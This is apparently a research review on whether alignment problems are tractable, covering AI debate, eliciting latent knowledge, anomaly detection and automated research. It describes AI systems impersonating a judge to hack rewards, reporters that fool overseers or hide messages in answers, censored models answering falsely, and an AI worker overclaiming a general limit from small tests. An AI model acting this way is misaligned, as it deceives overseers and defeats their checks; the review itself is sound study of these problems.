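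*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, used ambiguous words and chose a meaning later, or kept the debate going in circles. The researchers countered each tactic by changing the debate rules, which suggests that the fault was in the rules rather than the approach. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

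Their simplest example is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors are extremely hard to find, has any prime factors. An honest debater can cite a standard test showing that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest one replies that there is no prime factor below some number *X*, and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Splitting the claims into smaller ranges doesn't help, because nearly every range the judge checks will contain no factor.

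Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool anyone for long, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. But as far as they could tell, they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they had been studying. An honest argument can also be long and fragile, and they saw no way for a judge to tell it from a dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano thought the same obstacle might limit iterated amplification, another method of supervising AI by breaking hard questions into easier ones. That would not count as two independent failures, because debate and amplification both rely on this kind of breakdown. There was also no impossibility proof. Earlier mathematical results had favoured debate by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano argued that it was too optimistic to expect the same from debaters with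 limited power. A funder in 2020 had good reason to lower the odds on debate as it then stood, but much less reason to give up on supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors.

Later work got around part of the obstacle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen 2024) presented protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even against a far more powerful opponent. But the protocols require debaters to write out the entire argument in a form a person could check, which removes much of debate's original appeal.

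*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the step-by-step breakdown but changed the opponent's job. One debater, Alice, still divides the answer into claims. The other, Bob, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off it is.

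Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by only one percentage point. Alice gains very little from hiding the flaw, because she can't find it either.

The guarantee for honest arguments assumes that Alice can answer every claim she divides the problem into, and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the claims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each claim has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 5% × ρ chance of being wrong. When two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4,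 so the limit is 20%. For a proof with ten steps that must all be correct, ρ is 10 and the limit is 50%.

Stability also affects how many debates are needed for a useful training signal. The number grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds, so five rounds require about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10. The proof assumes that Alice makes only a few claims at a time, because the computation it allows Bob grows about eightfold with each additional claim.

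If an argument is unstable, an honest Bob still wins on average against a dishonest Alice, so the protocol remains safe. But an honest Alice can also lose, because the protocol can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones. Barnes and Christiano described this same difficulty, so the new protocol reduces the obstacle but does not remove it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a better protocol could do without stability. They also had to correct their main theorem after three of them found an error in an earlier definition of stability, which is a reason to check reports of progress on an obstacle as carefully as reports of failure.

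Solving the rest of this obstacle would not be enough to make debate work. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also requires good human input and guarantees about how thoroughly training explores possible behaviour. Whether debate works with stronger models is a separate, experimental question. Still, the obstacle was described precisely enough in 2020 for later researchers to work on it directly, and within five years they had shown that it does not defeat every argument.

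### Dismissing a family after a small test

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and reject a whole family of approaches after testing a few of its members. *SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail an AI system doing this. A researcher at IBM worked with two AI agents, a worker that ran experiments and a second agent that proposed ideas and criticised the worker's conclusions. Their two projects were to build small graph problems that existing solvers could not solve, and to design an algorithm for Market Split, a puzzle in which every variable is 0 or 1 and a set of equations must hold exactly.

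The worker repeatedly took small failed experiments as a reason to abandon a much larger family of ideas. In Market Split, the second agent proposed searching from many different mathematical starting points, and the worker recommended stopping after a few early comparisons. Later it compared two ways of choosing settings, found similar results in small samples, and concluded that it had reached a general limit. When challenged further, it withdrew that claim and built a stronger solver. The final algorithm searches from many starting points and found the first reported solutions computed without a graphics processor for 18 of 33 previously open puzzles.

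One of the worker's experiments shows how little a small test can prove. Short searches solved a smaller puzzle from 8 of 114 starting points (7%) and a larger one from none of 27. If the larger puzzle had been just as easy, all 27 searches would still have failed 14% of the time. The worker later revised its interpretation of the larger puzzle's result.

In the graph project, the worker set aside a method of generating problems that later turned out to be the best. The code and measurements were still on file, so when the researcher asked which method had the strongest evidence, the worker could return to it. Some of the early evidence was also unreliable because 24 solver runs had shared 16 processor cores. A solver that fails for lack of computing power makes a problem look harder than it is, so the team had to repeat those tests.

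The worker dropped one variant after a standard solver solved every test problem within seven seconds, and nothing in the account suggests that this was a mistake. Its errors came from extending a result to approaches it had not tested. To correct this, the second agent asked the worker to list the configurations it had tried separately from its conclusions about the wider family of approaches. A funder could ask the same of any team that reports a dead end.

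Human experts may be less prone to this error. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,465 records of people developing models for machine-learning competitions, and compared some of them with AI agents working on the same tasks. The experts returned to approaches they had set aside, but according to Verma and colleagues, the study's two agent systems rarely did. This fits Wu's result, although competitors see a score after each attempt and may go back for simpler reasons.

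Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers two projects with one researcher, that one of the team chose how to interpret the episodes, and that they made no comparison with a worker left to itself. The worker might have corrected some of its mistakes without help. But both projects had an unambiguous test of success, so a wrongly abandoned idea could later be shown to work. Many alignment problems have no such test, so a premature dismissal could stay on the record as evidence that the problem is intractable.

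## Failures under a worst-case standard: eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a method for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that would work however the model reasoned, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one consistent situation in which it would fail. They rejected many proposals this way, without running experiments. By the end of February 2022, they and outside contributors had produced more than 200 proposals, and none had solved the problem. How far those failures count against ELK depends on what each proposal tested and how much work went into it.

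### The builder-breaker method

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this way of working as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker invents a test case that specifies how the model reasons internally and how people judge its answers. The builder says what the method should produce in that case, and the breaker describes something bad that it could produce instead. The builder must then either show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible, or propose a new method.

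The breaker's story must be physically possible and free of contradictions, but it doesn't have to be likely. It can be vague as long as the breaker could fill in the details on request. The model in the story must understand a plain question about the world and know the correct answer, but give a clearly wrong one. Christiano and colleagues set aside borderline cases, which let them start work without a formal definition of knowledge.

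They hoped for one of two outcomes. The builder might find a method that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments. Or the breaker might find a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of and makes the problem itself look impossible. The second outcome would be real evidence of intractability, at least for the worst-case version of the problem, but reaching it takes much more than a long list of broken proposals.

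### The diamond in the vault

The standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next, given some camera footage and a plan of action. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the footage looks just as good.

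The predictor can predict the footage correctly in the second case only if its calculations take the picture into account, and in that sense it knows about the tampering. Solving ELK would mean training an extra component, the reporter, to use this knowledge when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays accurate on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal information into an answer. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two disagree only when the footage would fool people, and the training data contain no such cases because nobody could label them correctly. If people make mistakes in the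 labels, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

In the main test case, the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities, but the two nets have different variables. The predictor's net might record what occupies each point in space, while a person's records only whether an object is "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A direct translator has to map the predictor's variables onto the person's.

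### Proposals and their counterexamples

One way to separate the two reporters is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that predicts an ordinary viewer's beliefs would now make mistakes in training. But a reporter could predict what an extremely careful viewer would conclude after checking for every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would make no mistakes in training and still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

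The builder next proposes having AI assistants teach the operator that physics. Even assuming that the assistants are honest and work well, Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training, may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less compute than any process that explains them to people. A solution is allowed only a little more compute than training the vault system itself, so the compute could run out before the operator had learned everything the predictor knew.

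Other proposals leave the data unchanged and penalise features that a human simulator ought to have. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. A very large predictor is a counterexample, because the dictionary grows with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, and the human simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two.

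A cleverer penalty falls on reporters that rely on late steps in the predictor's calculations, because the predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the final footage. The breaker responds with a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the theft will happen. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are bound to think so can therefore rely on earlier steps than an honest one, and the penalty favours it.

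Christiano and colleagues went through nine strategies in this way, and all nine failed, though some failed less badly than others. Penalties on computing time and on inconsistent answers forced the breaker to make more demanding assumptions, and the researchers thought some version of each might still work. They had first suspected that the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favored the translator. By the end they thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest form of that difficulty, which is progress that a count of failed strategies does not show.

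### The 2022 prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder and offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. An entry could win without solving ELK. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required an entry to handle every counterexample ARC had already posted, including those added during the contest, so a winning entry forced ARC to think of a new one.

The first round of the ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, the contest had received 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

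The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help more than a human simulator's. But a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. Entrants responded by allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency. The organisers then pointed out that the reporter could still send messages through its answers to questions that the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. When tampering is possible, the footage also doesn't settle whether it has happened.

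Another winning proposal was based on a robber who covers the camera with a screen, each time twice as fast as the last. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching could notice. A human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe" between the ninth and tenth attempts, although the two robberies are almost identical. The proposal was therefore to penalise abrupt changes in answers. The organisers' counterexample was a predictor that stores facts as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes such a predictor's state but greatly changes what it represents, so an honest translator would also have to change its answers abruptly.

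A third idea, which earned only honourable mentions, was to reject any reporter that someone could easily adapt to predict human beliefs. The counterexample was a human simulator whose code was so scrambled that nobody could adapt it. This objection later influenced ARC's own plans.

The organisers were pleased with the number and quality of the entries, several of which contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and they admitted underestimating how much the proposals would converge. Eight families of ideas cover about 90% of the entries. Of the 29 prize-winning entries listed by family, 16 are in the family of proposals to train the reporter to be useful to another AI.

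The contest therefore tested far fewer than 197 independent ideas. The entrants may have converged because they had found most of the natural options, in which case the failures are evidence about the problem. Or they may have converged because they had all just read the same long document, with its reporter, its two Bayes nets and its list of penalties. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and if it is right, approaches that start from a different picture of the problem remained almost untested.

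### What a counterexample rules out

A valid counterexample shows that a proposal can't guarantee honest answers in every case. It is only weak evidence about whether the proposal would work on the models people actually build. Suppose a proposal has a 30% chance of working in practice, and a determined breaker would find a counterexample 95% of the time if the proposal would work and 99% of the time if it would not. Finding one lowers the 30% only to about 29%, because the breaker would nearly always find one either way.

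The failures also came quickly. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Nobody has published how long the contest entries took, but if they averaged a week each, all 197 took about four researcher-years. If a solvable problem has a 1% chance of a breakthrough per researcher-year, someone who started at even odds that the worst-case problem was solvable should still put the chance at 49% after those failures.

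That figure may be too high, because fast testing should also raise the success rate. If theorists can check dozens of ideas in the time an experimenter needs for one, a researcher-year at this stage might have a 10% chance of success, and four failed researcher-years would lower even odds to 40%. Either way, the number of rejected proposals is a poor guide to whether the problem is tractable. After rejecting all nine strategies in the original document, Christiano still gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year, though the other two authors had different views.

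The comparison with image classifiers is only partly useful here. An attacker can search for the worst possible image, so a worst-case weakness in a classifier soon becomes a practical one. Nobody searches for the worst way a predictor could reason, and the way of reasoning that training produces may be harmless. But if training produces a reporter that is a human simulator, the vault system's search for good-looking plans is likely to find ones that fool people.

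### Whether the standard makes sense

Christiano and colleagues chose such a strict standard mainly because they feared running out of time. A method that works on today's models may stop working soon after AI systems become better than people at important tasks, perhaps with little warning. A method that works no matter how a network reasons would not depend on a lucky outcome in training. The standard also gives theorists quick feedback, because they can work with toy cases instead of waiting for models capable enough to show the problem. Because it is so ambitious, it also rules out most ideas early, which narrows the search.

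The plainest objection is that developers only need a method that works for the predictors gradient descent actually produces, so a good method could fail the game because of a predictor that will never exist. The goal might also be impossible, since for any training method there may be some scheme for misbehaving that a sufficiently imaginative breaker will always find. Whether a story is plausible is also a matter of judgement, so it is hard for outsiders to check who has won a round.

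Another objection is that real networks are nothing like tidy Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues agree, but they reply that it would be strange for a method to work on a messy network and fail on a simple one, and they doubt that messiness would make honesty easier. This is a good reply to a builder who hopes complexity will solve the problem. It is less convincing for the several counterexamples that need a predictor so large, or with concepts so unlike ours, that translating its knowledge is harder than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues thought real models might reason in partly alien ways or might mostly use human concepts, and theoretical work alone cannot settle which is true.

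### Tests on models that give false answers

Experimenters have tried to settle some of this by training models to give wrong answers on purpose. These "quirky" models answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. Mallen and Belrose published the first tests in 2024. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises them, linear probes, the simple classifiers that also beat sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, could recover the correct answer from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. For questions this simple, something like a direct translator exists and is easy to find.

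Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the original work, describes a related approach to the same problem, telling a safe diamond from one that only looks safe, without asking what the model knows. The method is to learn what happens inside the model when it gets good results in the normal way, and then to raise an alarm when a good-looking result has a different cause.

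In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple versions of this on two models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy Alice questions, then measured how well the detectors identified Bob's behaviour on hard questions. This resembles the real problem, in which people can verify only the easy cases.

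Johnston and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier tests. Every normal question contained the name Alice and every abnormal one the name Bob, so a detector could succeed just by flagging unfamiliar names. When they used 16 names of each kind and kept some of them out of the detectors' training data, detection got worse or stayed the same on all but one dataset.

With the harder data, the best detector reached an average AUC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods may be useful when little is at stake but need real advances before anyone relies on them in dangerous situations.

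The detectors used many combinations of features and scoring rules, but their failures were not independent. Tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others, and two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.97. Nearly all the detectors also looked for statistical outliers. ARC had wanted to know *why* a model produced a result, and nobody has built a detector that can determine this, so the negative results count much more against the simpler versions of the approach than against the original idea.

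Models trained to be quirky may be a poor substitute for models that mislead people for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and Tran, 2026) studies a more natural case, Chinese models that developers trained to censor political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. When the researchers prompted a censored model to judge whether its own answers were true, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Their best methods for getting honest answers also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers.

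These results are encouraging for anyone who wants models to mislead people less often. They are weaker evidence about ELK as ARC defined it, because the researchers already knew what happened at Tiananmen and could check the answers. A method can do well on such questions by finding what informed people would say, as a human simulator does, but that approach would fail once the model had information that no person had.

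### From proposals to explanations

ARC's theorists stopped collecting proposals for reporters and turned to the more basic question of how to explain a network's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in untested cases. They started from the heuristic argument, a piece of reasoning that gives a good estimate without proving it, for example by treating two quantities as independent when there is no known connection between them.

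*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difference between this and ordinary testing by estimating what share of the numbers below 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 random numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%, because it assumes that the other numbers resemble the 1,000. A "mechanistic" estimate starts from a reason to expect half. It counts the 520 and assumes that half of the unchecked numbers also qualify, which gives about 50.000002%. That is much closer to the truth, but only because the reason for expecting half is a good one.

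The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants such estimates because a deceptive model might behave perfectly in every test its developers ran. Even without deception, rare disasters are hard to find by testing. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* adds that an automatic detector of catastrophes would not solve this, because sampling would still be too slow and a smarter model could fool the detector.

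The first results on language models were disappointing. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, describes experiments with transformers of one to four layers. Methods that used the model's internals did better than random sampling but worse than sophisticated black-box methods. The team then moved to simpler networks and to a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle, which is that some mechanistic method should always do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of a given design.

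In May 2026, the team had a clear success on one such design. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (a basic type of neural network) with random weights. Its method uses an approximate description of how activity in one layer is distributed to work out the distribution in the next, without running any inputs through the network. The description starts with averages and correlations and adds finer corrections as the computing budget allows.

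On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer, which is what ARC needs for estimating catastrophes. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also proved that for wide enough networks of fixed depth and small enough errors, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, and the method gets worse as networks get deeper.

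A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it contains no hidden knowledge. The plan for real models is to record each piece of structure as training adds it and use those records to correct the estimates. Tracking the network through training is meant to get around the scrambled reporter from the 2022 contest, since a finished network might be impossible to unscramble. That counterexample was still useful long after it had defeated the proposal. But according to the Alignment Research Center account, the team does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it this way, and continued failure on simple cases would be "a huge red flag".

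Mechanistic anomaly detection is in a worse position. ARC's researchers have mostly put it aside, and nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. The account's author can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

### Criticism and the position in 2026

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has examined several obstacles to the plan in a series of posts that ARC publicised. One concerns facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of its weights will show why those events happened. An explanation of the model therefore has to include some facts without explaining them. But if it can do this for "Obama" following "Barack", it might also do so for "the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to", and that kind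 of regularity could conceal deception.

ARC's current answer is to treat the model and its data differently. Training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so researchers must explain everything it computes. Nothing has shaped the outside world in that way, so researchers can learn about it from samples. This makes the distinction much clearer, but the team has spent little time on problems with real data and has not shown that it can separate the model from the data in practice. Another vocal critic, who had spent about three months at ARC, partly retracted earlier criticism in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*.

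Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the result, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

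This 10% and the 50% from 2021 are estimates of different things, so the difference between them does not show that five years of failure cut the odds to a fifth. The 2021 figure was the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists. The 10% is the chance that a particular team will complete a broader plan before a deadline, which could be small even if ELK is solvable.

Christiano also explains why a 10% chance may be worth pursuing. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and ARC's work is a backup for that case. He expects the next few years of this work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative 2% or so, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the agenda fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

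### Tractability in practice

The early failures should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the worst-case problem is tractable. The attempts took little time and overlapped heavily, and the successor agenda has also been small. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts it at one to ten full-time people, which is 4 to 40 researcher-years if that range held from 2022 to 2025. If a tractable problem has a 1% chance of a breakthrough per researcher-year, that much work without one would lower a 50% estimate of tractability to between 49% and 40%. Most of that work also followed one approach, so its failure would count more against mechanistic explanation than against ELK.

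ARC's second bet will provide better evidence. If its researchers still can't explain small trained networks after a serious attempt, that failure will deserve far more weight than another hundred broken proposals, because it will involve real, if simple, systems and the step on which the rest of the plan depends.

The early ELK work hardly bears on whether developers can get honest answers from real models in practice. Later experiments suggest that partial success is fairly easy when people also know what the model knows. A funder who wants fewer false answers from current models has good reason to keep funding the research, even if the worst-case agenda fails.

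The harder practical case, in which the model knows something its overseers don't, is still mostly untested. The closest experiments trained a detector on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, and their results depended heavily on the model and the task. Better tests would use questions that the method's developers could not answer themselves, and would withhold the correct answers from them. Repeated failure on such tests would be much stronger evidence that ELK is intractable in practice than anything in the 2022 contest.

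## Directions that were tried too early

A team can carry out a sound idea well and still fail because something it needs does not exist yet. A funder can't tell this from the record of an intractable problem, and more of the same work won't help, because the team would fail either way. The search for Air France Flight 447 had a similar problem. Ships listened for the plane's beacons, which had probably failed, so hearing nothing was little evidence that the wreckage was elsewhere.

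"It was too early" is also a convenient excuse, because people can say it about any failure and nobody can disprove it unless it comes with a prediction.

### How to test the claim

A direction is premature if it cannot advance until some tool, model capability or other result exists. Anyone who calls a failed direction premature should name the missing input and explain why the work can't proceed without it. They should also predict what result will follow once the input exists, and roughly how soon.

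Suppose a funder thinks a failed direction is equally likely to be premature or hopeless. Its researchers name a missing tool and predict a particular result within two years of getting it. If the direction was premature, they have an 80% chance of producing that result. If it was hopeless, they have a 10% chance of producing something that looks like it. Once they have had the tool for two years, the probability that the direction was premature rises from 50% to 89% if the result appears and falls to 18% if it doesn't. If the researchers had said only that things would improve one day, the funder would have learned almost nothing from two years of failure with the new tool.

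A claim that a direction was tried too early needs to explain why the missing input was essential, because nearly every project would benefit from faster computers or better models. Researchers can sometimes test that explanation by finding a substitute for the input. If people do the job of a machine that doesn't exist yet and the method still fails, the machine was probably not the only thing missing.

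### Neural networks after 1969

Neural networks are the usual example of an idea that came too early. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single trainable layer could not compute some simple functions, and they guessed that adding layers would not help. Interest in the field fell. The proof was correct, but it did not cover networks with several layers, which researchers learned to train with backpropagation in the 1980s.

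Recognising objects in ordinary photographs took much more data and faster hardware. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs in under a week, using two graphics processors made for video games. On a standard test, the right label was missing from its top five guesses 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the best rival. They wrote that faster processors and bigger datasets should be enough to improve the results further. Later networks did improve with both, although better designs contributed too.

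A funder in 1975 might have named the missing training method but could hardly have foreseen the processors or the millions of internet photographs that neural networks also needed. The test will therefore reject some directions that are premature. That is probably acceptable, since the alternative is to keep every failed direction open. Neural networks are also famous because they eventually worked, and ideas that failed even after the missing tool arrived are much easier to forget.

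### Debate before and after capable language models

Debate between AI systems is a well-documented example of an alignment direction that was tried too early. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They wanted the systems to argue in ordinary language, but noted that dialogue models were still "far from human performance".

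Their own experiment therefore used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels to a judge, a small network that saw only those pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This was encouraging but gave little evidence about arguments in words, which Irving and colleagues suggested testing with people in place of the machines.

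*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes one of the first larger experiments on debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The 194 judges had only 90 seconds with each story. They did better when they also had short excerpts the writers had chosen, but adding the writers' arguments did not improve their results further.

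The team suspected that the arguments had not helped because neither writer responded to the other. Six months later, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a round of counter-arguments, and the judges still did no better.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed the design much more. Judges saw only the short passages of the story that debaters quoted, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

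In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the story hidden but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model selected the most persuasive. All these experiments used the same collection of reading questions. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

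| Experiment | Debaters | Debate | Consultancy | No debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, human judges with limited time to read | Freelance writers | 72% | Not tested | 75% |
| 2023, human judges, story hidden | Mostly skilled human debaters | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| 2024, human judges, story hidden | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| 2024, AI judges, story hidden | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

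A lack of capable AI cannot explain the 2022 results, because the debaters were people. The success of human debaters a year later suggests that the earlier tests were badly suited to showing a benefit. In those tests, judges could look for the answer themselves and could not question the debaters. A funder would have been wrong to read the 2022 results as evidence against debate in general.

When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, debate did no better than consultancy. Prematurity is a better explanation for this result. The researchers suggested that the model might not yet argue or deceive as well as a person, though they said better prompts might also have helped.

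They also had a reason to expect improvement. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater should do less often. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant should do more often. Greater skill should therefore make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Three months later, Khan and colleagues found both effects as they made their models more persuasive. Claiming that a direction was tried too early requires a result of this kind, although this one came from a single type of question.

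### What better models have not fixed

In the experiments with hidden stories, some of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting passages the judge could not see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over asking the judge to answer alone. This is worrying because people supervising advanced AI will often have all the relevant information but not understand it.

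Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with no information hidden from the judges. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings is a small sample, but a funder can measure both conditions cheaply before paying for a large experiment.

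Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and evidence on that use took longer to arrive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as training made the debaters stronger. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger test on mathematics problems, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, with and without a critic, to test whether the critic would prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to get the judge's approval without solving the problem.

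Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that and the no-critic peak. The lasting accuracy is more useful than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

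The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because otherwise it won nearly every argument by writing too much. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They don't know whether the method's benefits extend to tasks without checkable answers.

Recent results with human judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology, with no text hidden. After a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give, while consultancy did not improve it. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. With AI judges, the effect of debate ranged from a clear gain to an apparent loss. In *AI Safety via Debate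 is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that the way arguments are presented can sway human judges regardless of which side is right.

Debate was therefore partly premature. Capable models produced gains that GPT-4 had not, first on questions about hidden text and later in training on mathematics. These results don't yet show that people can use debate to supervise AI on questions nobody can check, which was the point of the proposal. UK AISI's sketch of a safety case also requires a model trained this way to stay honest after deployment, which none of these experiments tested. Better debaters alone also don't remove the obfuscated-arguments obstacle. A funder should now expect results on questions nobody can check and, if none come, give less weight to the argument that debate needs stronger models.

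### AI as research labour

AI that can do research may be the newest tool that earlier attempts lacked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, wrote that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. When Anthropic announced the work in April 2026, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, it asked whether AI can help alignment researchers as much as it already helps the people building new models.

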